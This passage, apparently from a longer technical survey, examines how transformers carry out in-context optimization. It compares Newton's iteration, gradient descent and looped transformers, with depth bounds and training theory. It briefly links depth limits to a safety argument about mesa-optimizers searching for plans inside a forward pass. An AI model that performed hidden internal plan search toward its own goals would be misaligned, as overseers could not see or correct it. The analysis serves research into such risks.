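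The network's errors had an average similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's iteration and 0.957 with those of gradient descent. These averages alone are weak evidence, because both methods approach the same solution and eventually produce similar errors. The pattern across layers is more informative, since only the number of matching Newton iterations rises linearly with depth.

A harder test replaced the evenly spread inputs with inputs that had a condition number of 100. Their variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, and each task had its own randomly chosen directions. The network still matched Newton's iteration after 21 rounds, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Because the directions change from task to task, no fixed matrix suits every task, so the network can't rely on a stored preconditioner like the one Ahn and colleagues found in their networks.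 It has to work out the correction from the examples.

The 21 rounds are more than the nine calculated above partly because Fu and colleagues start Newton's iteration from a multiple of S instead of the identity. The initial error then depends on S², whose condition number is κ². At κ = 100, this raises the count from 9 to 16, as shown in the last row of the table. The count also rises because a few dozen random examples in 20 dimensions give a much more uneven S than the distribution they come from.

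The researchers claim only that the network uses some second-order method, one that uses curvature as well as slope. The progress of BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, tracks the network's progress across layers just as that of Newton's iteration does. The researchers also cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and reach similar rates. This makes the result easier to reconcile with GD++, which also reduces the condition number at each layer.

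### One layer per Newton iteration

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Each token stores an example's input x and the product Mx, where M is the current guess for the inverse. An attention head uses Mxⱼ as both key and value and the input xₜ as the query vector. Up to scale, it computes

Σⱼ (Mxⱼ)(Mxⱼ·xₜ) = MSMxₜ.

The attention layer subtracts half of MSMxₜ from Mxₜ, and the feed-forward part doubles the result to give (2M − MSM)xₜ, the new product that the next layer uses. Three layers at the beginning set up the first guess at the inverse, and five at the end turn the finished inverse into a prediction. An earlier construction used 13 layers for each iteration.

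In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduced the overhead to three layers, using linear attention without softmax to run T iterations in T + 3 layers. Each token vector needs about 4d entries, because the network has to keep intermediate matrices that gradient descent never stores. Width also mattered in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, where networks with 12 layers and one head solved the 20-dimensional tasks when their token vectors had 32 or 64 entries, but failed with smaller ones.

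The trained network covers about three iterations per layer, while the proofs provide only one. The proofs show only that a certain number of layers is enough, so a better design may exist, and the GPT-2 network also contains a softmax and other components that the constructions leave out. The number of iterations per layer may also depend on the number of layers. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), transformers of different depths learned a task that takes seven steps to solve with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages through a tree. The deeper networks spread the same computation over all their layers, though networks below a minimum depth predicted less well. If regression networks do the same, the rate of three iterations per layer is specific to this 12-layer model and this task.

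Some layers may also do no optimization at all. When Fu and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a small neural network that used the tanh function, the transformer's first five layers only prepared the data, and fast progress began after that. The transformer also matched reference algorithms much less closely on such tasks. An LSTM, which reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running memory, gained nothing from depth. A readout from the first of its ten layers predicted as well as one from the last.

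### Logistic regression

A single inverse solves least squares because its curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, where each label yᵢ is −1 or +1, the curvature changes with w. Giannou and colleagues worked with the loss

f(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (μ/2)‖w‖²,

where the last term discourages large coefficients. Newton's method for minimizing a function repeats the step

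w ← w − s·H(w)⁻¹∇f(w),

where H(w) is the matrix of curvatures at w, ∇f(w) is the gradient and s is a step size. Every step needs a new inverse, so a network has to run the iteration from the previous sections many times inside each step of this method.

The construction uses feed-forward layers to approximate the logistic function and attention to multiply matrices. It first estimates the gradient and the curvatures, then uses up to 2k layers for k rounds of matrix inversion, and finally approximates the step size. One step of Newton's method takes at most 11 + 2k layers. The bound on k grows with the logarithm of the largest condition number and, extremely slowly, with the accuracy required. With μ = 0.1, inputs of length at most 1 and an error of 0.01 allowed per step, one step takes at most about 27 layers if the logarithms in the bound are base two.

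After an initial phase, the number of steps grows only like log log(1/ε), where ε is the final error allowed. But the network is very wide. Its width grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the allowed error would multiply the width by 256. A bound this large has little relevance to practical networks, but it shows that low depth can be achieved in a proof by allowing enormous width.

Giannou and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on problems with five dimensions and 26 examples, using the solution from Newton's method as the training target. The trained networks reached a low loss with far fewer layers than the construction, for which the comparison allowed 13 layers per Newton step. In the first few layers, they also did better than Newton's method itself. This is good evidence that the construction overstates the depth required, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the networks learned,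 because training only rewarded them for giving the same final answer.

First-order methods can also work in this setting, as *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows with a construction for a version of logistic regression with more than two labels. A logarithmic number of layers collects the necessary statistics, and each further layer takes one gradient step. A Newton step on the same kind of loss takes many layers, but far fewer Newton steps are needed for high accuracy. Counting either kind of step would therefore be misleading without also stating how many layers each one takes.

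### How degree limits depth

A weaker limit remains even with fast algorithms, and it comes from the arithmetic of attention. A linear attention head multiplies a value, a key and a query vector together. Adding these products or multiplying them by stored weights doesn't raise their degree as polynomials. If the token entries have degree at most p in the original data before a layer, they have degree at most 3p after it. L layers can therefore reach degree at most 3^L.

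In the gradient descent construction, the degree grows much more slowly because the inputs never change. The key and query vectors each have degree one, so every layer raises the degree of the label slot by two. Since S is a product of two inputs, each layer adds one power of S. After L layers, the factor that multiplies the error is a polynomial in S of degree L, the same as after L gradient steps.

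If the layers also transform the inputs, the key and query vectors grow in degree too, and the degree can triple with each layer. GD++ transforms the inputs so that each curvature λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which has degree three in λ. The error factor can then reach degree 1, 4, 13 and 40 in S after one, two, three and four layers, or (3^L − 1)/2 after L layers.

After t steps, the accelerated method's error factor is a Chebyshev polynomial of degree t. No other polynomial of that degree with fixed coefficients guarantees a smaller error over the same range of curvatures. Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction in error at κ = 100 therefore requires a degree of at least 38. A linear attention network with fixed coefficients needs at least 38 layers to do this if it leaves the inputs unchanged. If it transforms them, three layers are too few because they reach only degree 13, but four might be enough.

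This is only a lower bound. Four layers that can reach degree 40 may still not produce the best polynomial of that degree, because they have few adjustable numbers for setting all its coefficients. Newton's iteration uses a much higher degree than necessary, since nine rounds produce a polynomial of degree 512 when degree 38 would be enough. Its advantage is that one simple rule generates the whole polynomial.

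Giannou and colleagues use a similar count to explain their results on linear regression. Starting from a symmetric matrix A, linear attention can reach A³ after one layer and A⁹ after two. Newton's iteration, with its first guess proportional to A, reaches A³ after one step and A⁷ after two. A third-order version, which cubes the error in each step instead of squaring it, reaches A⁵ and A¹⁷. By this count, a linear attention network has slightly more capacity than Newton's iteration but less than the third-order version. When they trained such networks with one to six layers on problems with ten dimensions and 50 examples, the results fell between the two methods, as the count predicts.

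The networks' performance stopped improving after about four layers, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training deeper linear networks. The researchers also varied one coordinate of a test input while keeping everything else fixed, which should change the prediction linearly. It nearly did within the range of the training data, but not outside it. High-degree polynomials commonly have this weakness, since they can follow a line closely over one interval and bend away sharply beyond it. An algorithm such as Newton's iteration would have kept giving linear predictions, so the networks had learned a shortcut that worked for typical inputs.

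The tripling rule doesn't apply to transformers that use softmax, layer normalization or most feed-forward networks, because these are not polynomials. Three Newton iterations multiply the degree by about eight, which one layer of linear attention cannot do, but the GPT-2 network of Fu and colleagues has these non-polynomial parts, so the rule doesn't limit it. The rule also doesn't cover Hagiwara's network, which uses normalization to divide. A lower bound on the depth of complete transformers needs a different argument, such as those behind the bounds for varied tasks in the next section.

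### When one step takes many layers

All the examples so far optimize a short list of coefficients. A gradient step takes much more sequential work if the coefficients are the weights of a neural network. Each step requires running the network forward to find its errors, working backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to them, and then updating the weights. Neural networks are usually trained this way, but here a larger network would have to do these calculations inside its own forward pass.

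Gradient descent on a very small inner network still takes few transformer layers. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that 2L transformer layers can approximate L gradient steps on a two-layer network, or two layers per step. The guarantee is weaker than for linear regression because the loss of a neural network can have many local minima, and a tiny error in one step may lead later steps toward a different one.

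Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, built a much larger example. Their outer transformer uses fewer than two billion parameters to simulate a complete language model, such as OPT-125M, which has 125 million. The outer network's own weights are fixed, so it keeps the inner model's weights in extra tokens at the start of its input, where attention can read them and later layers can update them. They estimate that earlier constructions would have needed trillions of parameters to simulate a far simpler model.

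Most of this reduction in size comes from making the gradient less exact. The simulation ignores how a weight affects the attention scores, and within attention it updates only the matrices that produce the values. Even so, each layer of the inner model needs one set of modules to run it forward, another of about the same size to pass gradients backward, and a third to update its weights. For OPT-125M, each set has about 0.4 billion parameters.

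Depth matters more here than parameter count. OPT-125M has 12 layers. One gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass through them, and the updated model then needs another forward pass to make its prediction. That makes 36 inner layers in sequence, each of which takes several layers of the outer network. Three gradient steps would bring the total to 84 inner layers. The researchers tried no more than three steps because more would have made the outer model too deep to run experiments on.

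This is a construction, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that it gives limited insight into existing language models. The design also differs from a standard language model in that tokens in the training part of the input can attend to later tokens. It does show that a large transformer could in principle train a fairly capable model on whatever text it receives, including, as Panigrahi and colleagues point out, harmful text. But if an internal optimizer had to learn by changing the weights of a deep inner model, fixed depth would limit it to a few steps.

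### Starting points and stored corrections

The depth-limit argument also assumes that a few steps can achieve only weak optimization. Trainable Transformer in Transformer is a useful test because it reports noticeable gains from a single simulated step. On seven text classification tasks without worked examples, OPT-125M averaged 68.6% accuracy. The simulated update raised this to 72.0%, while actually updating the model's weights gave 73.2%. Across the settings tested, the researchers report average gains of 4 to 16 percentage points from one step.

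One step is enough for such gains because OPT-125M had already learned a great deal about language from the very large number of updates in its ordinary training. The step in the forward pass only adapts the trained model to one input. A single step from random weights would hardly produce a usable language model.

In the regression example, a good starting point saves a slow algorithm many more steps than a fast one. If training supplies a first guess 100 times closer to the solution, then at κ = 100 gradient descent needs 116 steps instead of 346 to reach the same final accuracy. Newton's iteration needs seven rounds instead of nine.

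A head start improves the result without adding optimization power to the forward pass, because most of the improvement happened during training. For mesa-optimizers, the argument about depth concerns searching for a plan during the forward pass. A model that instead recalls a nearly finished plan and makes one adjustment may be just as effective, but it is limited to plans close to something it learned earlier.

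A stored preconditioner, by contrast, makes each step in the forward pass more powerful. But it cannot help when every task has its own directions, as in the harder test by Fu and colleagues. They note that computing the ideal preconditioner seems to be about as hard as solving the regression problem itself.

### Many candidates at once

A wide network could also optimize in few steps by producing many candidate solutions in parallel, scoring each one, and keeping the best. If the candidates are random, the best of N is typically in the top 1/N of all possibilities. In the measure from the first section, that is about log₂ N halvings of the search space. Choosing from 1,024 candidates gives about 10 halvings and a million gives about 20, even if the network takes no gradient steps.

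In the two-example problem, each gradient step gained slightly less than two thirds of a bit, so the best of 1,024 random guesses would be worth about 16 steps. But in 20 dimensions, a random guess that comes 1,000 times closer to a solution has to land in a region that makes up only 1 part in 10⁶⁰ of the space. Reaching a region that small takes about 199 halvings, or roughly 10⁶⁰ random guesses. At κ = 100, nine Newton iterations guarantee the same improvement.

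Training can teach a network to propose good candidates instead of random ones, just as it supplies good starting points. The candidates can also be whole methods rather than individual solutions. *Transformers as Statisticians* shows that a transformer can choose between algorithms based on the examples in its input, which might mean running several in parallel and using the one that fits those examples best. Choosing among ten methods adds only about three halvings, but each method may already have done a lot of optimization.

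Parallel search works well when the network can generate all its candidates without knowing how any of them scored, but it is much less useful when a good proposal depends on the result of an earlier one. A chess player has to find an unexpected move before considering a reply to it, and a network has to evaluate a plan before it can fix the plan's flaws. These rounds of feedback have to happen in sequence, and inside a forward pass each one takes at least part of a layer.

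## Do looped transformers learn to run iterative algorithms?

Looped transformers do learn to run iterative algorithms on small regression tasks. A single layer trained to run many times in a row improves its answer from loop to loop and can match a network with twelve separate layers. Researchers have also proved that, for linear attention, the best shared weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent per loop, and that an idealized form of training finds them. However, the trained networks behave this way only on inputs like those in training, and most of the proofs leave out softmax and noisy labels.

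A looped model can express an algorithm if some setting of its weights runs that algorithm. Training may lead to a different setting, so the claim that a model learns the algorithm needs separate evidence.

### What a loop can express

Gradient descent suits a loop because it repeats one rule. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, every layer can have the same weights, so applying one layer T times takes T gradient steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, turned this into an error bound. Their task is a kind of reversed regression. The input holds noiseless examples of a hidden linear rule together with a target number a, and the network has to output a vector whose product with the rule's coefficients equals a. With weights set by hand, the output after T loops is a times the coefficients that T gradient steps would find, and the error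 is at most

|a| · exp(−T/2κ).

The proof uses a step size of one divided by the largest curvature. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/κ, which is less than exp(−1/κ). After T steps, the squared distance is at most exp(−T/κ) times its starting value, and taking the square root gives the bound.

At κ = 100, the bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error after 1,382 loops, compared with 346 gradient steps in the previous section. Part of the difference comes from a loose proof, which uses only the fact that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ at each step. The distance itself shrinks by that factor, which lowers the count to 688. The rest of the difference comes from the step size, which is about half the best fixed one. Chen and colleagues tested the bound on four-dimensional problems with average condition numbers between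 1.6 and 4.6, and the error always fell faster than the bound requires. But they ran gradient descent itself, so the test doesn't show what a trained transformer does.

The bound also assumes that the step size fits the examples in each input. A network with fixed weights has to use the same step size for every input unless it computes a better one during the forward pass. That step size has to be small enough for the sharpest curvature in any task. The relevant κ is then the ratio of the largest curvature across all tasks to the smallest, which can be large even if κ is small for each task alone.

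In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) asked how many layers a network needs to solve every noiseless regression task whose curvatures lie within a given range, where κ is the ratio of the range's two ends. The number depends on whether the layers can change the stored inputs or only the labels.

| Type of layer | Separate layers | One looped layer |
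|---|---|---|
| Changes only the labels | about √κ | about κ |
| Can also change the inputs | about log κ | about log κ |

These are orders of growth, not exact counts. The bounds for separate layers are tight, meaning a construction achieves them and a proof rules out doing much better. With too few layers, the network's answer to some task in the range is off by at least half the correct value. Looping does no worse than separate layers in the general case, but it does worse in the restricted case because the loop stores only one step size and cannot follow the Chebyshev schedule. The Newton construction by Fu and colleagues already uses the same weights for every iteration, so Gatmiry and colleagues count it as a looped transformer with eight extra layers.

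The lower bounds on depth come from rescaling a task. If all the example inputs and labels grow by the same factor, the hidden rule and the right answer for the query stay the same. But the network's output is a polynomial in that factor, and it is zero when the factor is zero. To be correct across the whole range of factors, the polynomial has to rise from zero and then stay almost flat over a long interval, which takes a high degree and therefore many layers. The argument also works if attention passes its matching scores through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

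The argument doesn't work for softmax, whose weights change in a more complicated way as the scores grow. Layer normalization would also weaken it, because rescaling the inputs to a standard size would make the task much the same at every scale. The bounds therefore show that a varied set of tasks can require depth, but they don't set a minimum depth for the transformers in ordinary use.

### Why shared weights favor a repeated rule

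A restricted layer multiplies the remaining error by I − SA, where S is the curvature matrix for the current task and A is the layer's stored preconditioner. A loop uses the same A at every step, so it can only raise this factor to a power, while separate layers can multiply the error by different factors.

Suppose training includes just two kinds of task, one with curvature 1 in every direction and one with curvature 8. Two separate layers can solve both exactly. The first takes steps of size 1 and the second steps of size 1/8, so a task with curvature λ keeps a fraction

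(1 − λ)(1 − λ/8)

of its error, up to sign. This is zero at λ = 1 and at λ = 8. But at λ = 4.5 it is −1.53, so the two layers make the initial guess worse. A layer that runs twice with step size 2/9 leaves (1 − 2λ/9)² of the error instead. It does worse on the training tasks, where 60% of the error remains, but it leaves no more than that anywhere between 1 and 8.

The difference between looped and separate layers grows with depth. After 20 loops, at most 0.7% of the error remains anywhere in the range. A stack of 20 separate layers could use step size 1 in nineteen of them and 1/8 in the last. Its training loss would still be zero, as low as any safer stack's, but at λ = 4.5 it would multiply the error by almost ten billion.

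Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this. For some training distributions, a model with separate layers can minimize the training loss while its loss on other tasks in the same range grows at least in proportion to 9^(L−1), where L is the number of layers. An exponentially small shift in the task distribution is then enough to cause a sizable error. The theorem shows that such a solution exists among those that minimize the training loss, but training might still tend to find a better one.

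In their experiments, separate layers were indeed more fragile. The researchers trained networks on tasks with a few evenly spaced curvatures between 1 and 8, then tested them on curvatures up to 0.5 away. The looped networks did better in every setting, and their advantage was largest with the fewest training curvatures. With the most varied training, they became almost perfectly robust. When training covered the whole range instead, a layer looped L times did about as well as L separate layers, so looping improved robustness with little loss of performance.

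A loop is safe only within a limited range of curvature, because repeating a step that is too large magnifies the error. In the example above, a task with curvature 10 lies outside the range, and 20 loops multiply its error by about 55. The theorem on robust loops therefore requires training to include enough tasks with curvature near the top of the range in every direction. The best shared weights then also work for other mixtures of tasks, except where the curvature falls in a narrow band at the top of the range. This band shrinks as the number of loops grows. With ten dimensions, a target loss of 0.01 and 100 loops, its width is about 7% of the largest curvature, plus a margin that depends on the training tasks.

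Sharing weights also affects how the loss changes from layer to layer. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that all layers of a restricted network must have the same weights if its average loss changes in only one direction with depth, whatever the covariance of the inputs. They suggest that looped models suit early exit, where a model stops once its answer is good enough. They also give a stopping rule for networks with linear attention. The label slots hold the residuals, so when these are small enough, the prediction is accurate and the network can skip the remaining layers.

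A steady fall in loss with depth depends on a safe step size as well as on shared weights. For any given covariance, a looped model's loss eventually changes in only one direction, but that direction is up if the stored step is too large for the task, as with curvature 10 above.

Training also pushes a looped transformer toward a rule that works at every pass. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) shows that, in a looped attention layer, every pass contributes to the gradient of the shared weights. A change that helps at one pass but hurts at the others therefore does little to reduce the loss. The paper also gives conditions under which this combined gradient points in broadly the same direction as the gradient for a single pass, and uses the result to justify training in two phases. A later section examines a safety argument about learned optimizers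 that also relies on this preference for a reusable rule.

### A trained loop against twelve separate layers

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, tested whether ordinary training makes a loop behave like an iterative algorithm. They used the GPT-2 design, with softmax attention and feed-forward parts, and compared one looped layer with twelve separate ones. The looped model had 0.79 million parameters and the standard model 9.48 million. Both had to predict the output of a hidden function from examples, and the hidden functions were of four kinds:

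- linear rules with 20 inputs
- sparse linear rules, in which only 3 of 20 coefficients were not zero
- decision trees of depth four
- small neural networks with 100 hidden units.

If P stands for the input and Y for the looped model's current state, each loop computes

Y ← M(Y + P),

where M is the shared layer and Y starts at zero. Adding P again each time keeps the examples available. The training loss averages the prediction errors over the last few loops instead of looking only at the final one. For linear rules, the model ran for 20 loops and the loss covered the last 15. Measuring fewer loops saves memory but can hurt performance, while measuring more can make training unstable.

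This loss rewards a model for reaching a good answer early and keeping it, which partly explains why the trained models settled near a fixed point before the last training loop. The result shows that a softmax layer can learn to converge, but it doesn't show that sharing weights is enough to make it do so.

The looped model matched the standard one on linear rules, where it came close to exact least squares, and on decision trees and neural networks. It did better than the standard model on sparse rules. With 40 examples of a sparse rule, the errors were as follows:

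| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Exact least squares | 0.00000000000008 |
| Lasso | 0.00013 |
| Looped transformer | 0.00061 |
| Standard transformer | 0.0017 |

With fewer than ten examples, the looped model had a smaller error than Lasso, a form of regression that favors solutions with many zero coefficients. Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a preference for simple solutions. With 40 examples, least squares can recover the rule almost exactly, but the looped model is much less accurate. Gradient descent would keep reducing the error with more steps, whereas the looped model seems to have learned an approximation with an error floor. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge such a floor.

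The looped model uses fewer parameters but doesn't reduce computation. With 12 loops, it did worse than the twelve-layer model, although both applied the same number of layers. One looped layer needed about 20 loops to match 8 separate layers. Similarly, von Oswald and colleagues had found that ten loops of one linear layer did worse than five separate layers. A loop therefore can't be counted as equivalent to a separate layer, even when both models solve the same task.

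The required number of loops also varied with the task, and the pattern is hard to interpret. Training used 70 loops for decision trees, 20 for both kinds of linear rules, and only 12 for neural networks, which are usually harder to learn than linear rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that the number of loops could measure how difficult a task is for a transformer. The number may partly reflect how good a fit the model can reach, since a rough approximation takes fewer loops.

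The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover quantities from the model's state after each layer or loop. These included Xᵀy, which determines the first gradient step from zero, and the exact least-squares solution. The probe did best around the tenth layer of the standard model and then got worse, while in the looped model it improved with every loop. We would expect this improvement from repeated refinement, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, because gradient descent and Newton's iteration both bring the state closer to the least-squares solution and would both improve the probe's results.

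On unfamiliar inputs, the looped model did better than the standard model when the variance was uneven, but worse when all the inputs were three times larger than in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that it had not found a general algorithm and only imitates one on inputs like those it was trained on. Tripling the inputs makes the curvature nine times larger, so real gradient descent with a fixed step size could fail too. The model's failure on larger inputs is therefore weaker evidence for their conclusion than the error floor, which an exact algorithm would not have.

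The looped model also needed fewer distinct training tasks than the standard model when the researchers used a fixed set of ten-dimensional tasks instead of generating new ones. They attribute this to the looped model having fewer parameters.

### What the best shared weights do

Experiments like these cannot show which algorithm is best for a loop. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) answers that question for a simpler model, which applies one layer of linear attention L times and can change only the labels. The inputs in each task follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ\*, the labels have no noise, and there are more examples than dimensions.

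A network of this type performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent with the same matrix A each time. Training has to choose A, along with an extra vector u that can add a linear function of the inputs to the labels. When u is zero, the average loss is

E tr[(I − A^½ S A^½)^(2L)],

where S is again the matrix of curvatures in one task, E is the average over tasks, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. If S were the same in every task, A could be its inverse and the loss would be zero. In reality, S varies around Σ\* because each task has a finite number of random examples. The theorem shows that with enough examples, every choice of weights that minimizes the loss has u = 0 and an A close to the inverse of Σ\*. The best loop therefore uses the typical curvature of the tasks as its preconditioner and takes L gradient steps with it.

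The loss is not convex, which means training could in principle get stuck in a poor solution. For the case where Σ\* is the identity and u stays at zero, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen. As long as the loss is not already very small,

(size of the gradient)² ≥ (1/16) · loss^((2L−1)/L).

A high loss therefore always comes with a slope that training can follow. Gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, lowers the loss and moves A close to its best value. As L grows, the exponent rises from 1 toward 2, so the guaranteed slope becomes flatter at small losses. In the experiments, training also took longer to converge with more loops.

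Ahn and colleagues had shown only that the loss is flat at such solutions in deeper networks with separate layers. Sharing weights makes the problem easier to analyze because there is only one A to find. Gatmiry and colleagues characterize the best weights for only one restricted family of layers, and their proof about training covers only one covariance, so *Context Collapse* (2026) overstates their results by crediting them with the first full account of what looped transformers learn from training on this task.

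The theorem also requires an enormous number of examples. With two loops and ten dimensions, it guarantees that A is within 10% of the inverse covariance only if each task has about 4 × 10²¹ examples. In the experiments, A came very close to the predicted value with ordinary numbers of examples, and even with fewer examples than dimensions, so the conclusion seems to hold far beyond the conditions covered by the proof.

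### More loops than one

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* makes the more serious criticism that the earlier theorem applies only when there are far more examples than dimensions. In that setting, S is almost the same in every task, so a single preconditioned step is already nearly exact and extra loops can improve accuracy only slightly.

The theorem's bound on the loss is even higher than the loss after one gradient step. With L loops, d dimensions and n examples, the bound grows in proportion to L · 4^L and shrinks only with the square root of n, while the loss after one step is proportional to d²/n. For ten dimensions and two loops, the theorem requires about 655 million examples, and it then guarantees a loss of at most 1. A network that always predicts zero has a loss of 10, and one ordinary gradient step with the best step size would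 reach about 0.0000002.

The criticism applies to the proof, not to the trained networks. Gatmiry and colleagues found in their experiments that more loops gave a lower loss, as one would expect from gradient descent. The bound in the proof gets worse with each loop, so it cannot explain this improvement.

The 2025 paper closes most of this gap for the same type of model with Σ\* equal to the identity. It needs only slightly more examples than dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and a number of loops proportional to log d. Gradient flow then reaches any loss above a floor of order

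(L² d log² d / n)^L.

When n is large enough, the quantity in brackets is less than one, so raising it to the power L makes the floor very low. The paper concludes that any loop with L ≥ 2 has an asymptotically lower loss than a single layer.

The improvement comes from a better estimate of how much S varies. The earlier proof bounded the high powers of S by counting combinations of random variables, and the errors in this estimate built up with each loop. The new proof separates typical tasks, where S is close to the identity, from rare ones, where it is far from it. In typical tasks, each step therefore shrinks the error at a predictable rate. The other tasks are so rare that they add little to the average.

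The number of loops grows with log d because the loss adds up the errors in all d directions. With four times as many examples as dimensions, for instance, the curvatures in a large random task range from about 0.25 to 2.25. This makes κ about 9, and the best fixed step multiplies the squared error in each direction by at most 0.64. If the total loss starts at d and has to fall to 1/d, 100 dimensions require at most 21 loops and 10,000 require at most 42, so squaring the number of dimensions doubles this bound.

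Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the earlier bound and contrast it with their own, which falls exponentially with the number of loops. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues chose their weights by hand and proved what those weights do, while Gatmiry and colleagues proved which weights are best and that training approaches them. The 2025 result is the more useful improvement because it gives a good error bound for weights that training finds.

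### Noise, softmax and classification

All the theorems so far assume noiseless labels. They also assume linear attention, except for the lower bounds on depth, which also cover ReLU attention. Without noise, further steps are worthwhile as long as any error remains. With noisy labels, exact least squares fits some of the noise, so gradient descent can do better by stopping early. The best number of loops may then be finite even with unlimited compute.

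Yang and colleagues trained their looped model on labels without noise, then tested it on noisy linear rules. Exact least squares is especially sensitive to noise when there are about as many examples as dimensions, and the looped model's error rose less at that point than the standard model's. They compare the effect to a mild penalty on large coefficients. This result doesn't show which algorithm a looped model would learn if it were trained with noise.

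Softmax attention makes it harder for a loop to converge. A loop converges from any starting state if the shared layer always brings two states closer together. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that softmax attention often pushes states apart instead, so the loop becomes unstable or oscillates. According to the paper, a looped model with a single attention head needs special regularization during training to avoid this. Yang and colleagues trained their softmax model without explicit regularization, but it had eight heads, received the input again at every loop, and had a loss that rewarded stable answers.

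For classification, softmax turns out to be an advantage. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* considers examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ of −1 or +1, which a linear rule separates without error. It uses the exponential loss

f(w) = (1/n) Σ exp(−w·zᵢ), with zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ.

Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives

−Σ zᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σ exp(−w·zᵢ).

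The normalized gradient is minus a weighted average of the zᵢ, where the weights are the softmax of the scores −w·zᵢ. One softmax head can therefore compute it exactly, and L layers take L steps of normalized gradient descent.

Training a single layer finds these weights even though its targets come from ordinary gradient descent. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, the inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples is at least of order d². Only two numbers in the weights move away from zero, one that sets the step size and one that rescales the inputs, and both converge. Running the trained layer L times gives a looped model that also works on many non-Gaussian input distributions.

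After L loops, the error in the direction of the learned rule is at most of order

log n / (αL) + d log ρ / n,

where α is the step size in the training targets and ρ grows with the size of the problem and the certainty required. The second term doesn't depend on L, so at some point only more examples can reduce the guaranteed error. The first term falls much more slowly than in regression. Halving it takes twice as many loops, while in least squares with κ = 100, about 35 further gradient steps halve the error at any stage.

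This brings the theory closer to standard attention, but it shows less about how looped models learn than the regression results do. Training produces one good step without a loop, and the researchers repeat that step afterward. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a softmax model trained with its loop in place would learn the same rule.

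## What happens when a looped model runs longer than it was trained to?

Looped language models have so far gained little from running more loops than they were trained with. Their predictions stop improving near the trained loop count, then either stay about the same or get worse. A user can choose any loop count at inference, but training largely determines how many of those loops improve the predictions. Gradient descent on a single variable illustrates the possible outcomes.

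### Convergence and divergence in one variable

Take a loss with one coefficient w, whose best value is m, and curvature λ:

L(w) = (λ/2)(w − m)².

The gradient is λ(w − m), so a loop that takes one gradient step of size η computes

w ← w − ηλ(w − m).

Subtracting m from both sides shows that each loop multiplies the error, w − m, by 1 − ηλ. After T loops, the error is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. The error shrinks if ηλ is between 0 and 2 and grows if ηλ is above 2. With λ = 2, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.8 each loop, and a step size of 1.1 multiplies it by −1.2.

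| Loops | Error with η = 0.1 | Error with η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38.3 |

With the larger step size, each loop moves w past the solution to a point farther away on the other side. At exactly ηλ = 2, the factor is −1, so w alternates between two points equally far from the solution.

With the smaller step size, the steps shrink in proportion to the error. If one loop moves w by a distance s, the next moves it by 0.8s and the one after that by 0.64s. No matter how many loops follow the one that moved w by s, together they move it by at most 4s.

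Once the state reaches the fixed point, further loops leave it unchanged because they apply the same weights to the same state. The prediction depends only on the final state, so it stops changing too. Progress can resume only if something else changes, for example when the model moves on to the next token.

Settling at a fixed point does no harm if that point is the right answer, but a trained block may settle somewhere else. Suppose training always runs a loop exactly twice, starting from w = 0, and the right answer is 3. The update w ← 0.5w + 2 gives 2 after one loop and 3 after two, so its training error is zero. Further loops give 3.5 and 3.75 and converge to 4, which is wrong, because the training loss didn't depend on any loop after the second.

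### Feeding the input back in

The gradient step can also be written as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλm.

The first term keeps part of the old state, and the second adds information from the examples, which determine the best value m. Without the second term, a convergent loop would shrink w to zero on every problem and lose any information in its starting point.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent in this way to explain the design of its 3.5-billion-parameter looped language model. Two layers prepare the input, four form the shared block, and two produce the output. In every loop, the shared block receives the prepared input and its own previous state. The state starts as random noise, which encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

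Feeding the input back in is unnecessary if the state preserves the data. The regression layers of von Oswald and colleagues preserve it by leaving the input part of each token unchanged. Such a loop has many fixed points, one for each problem.

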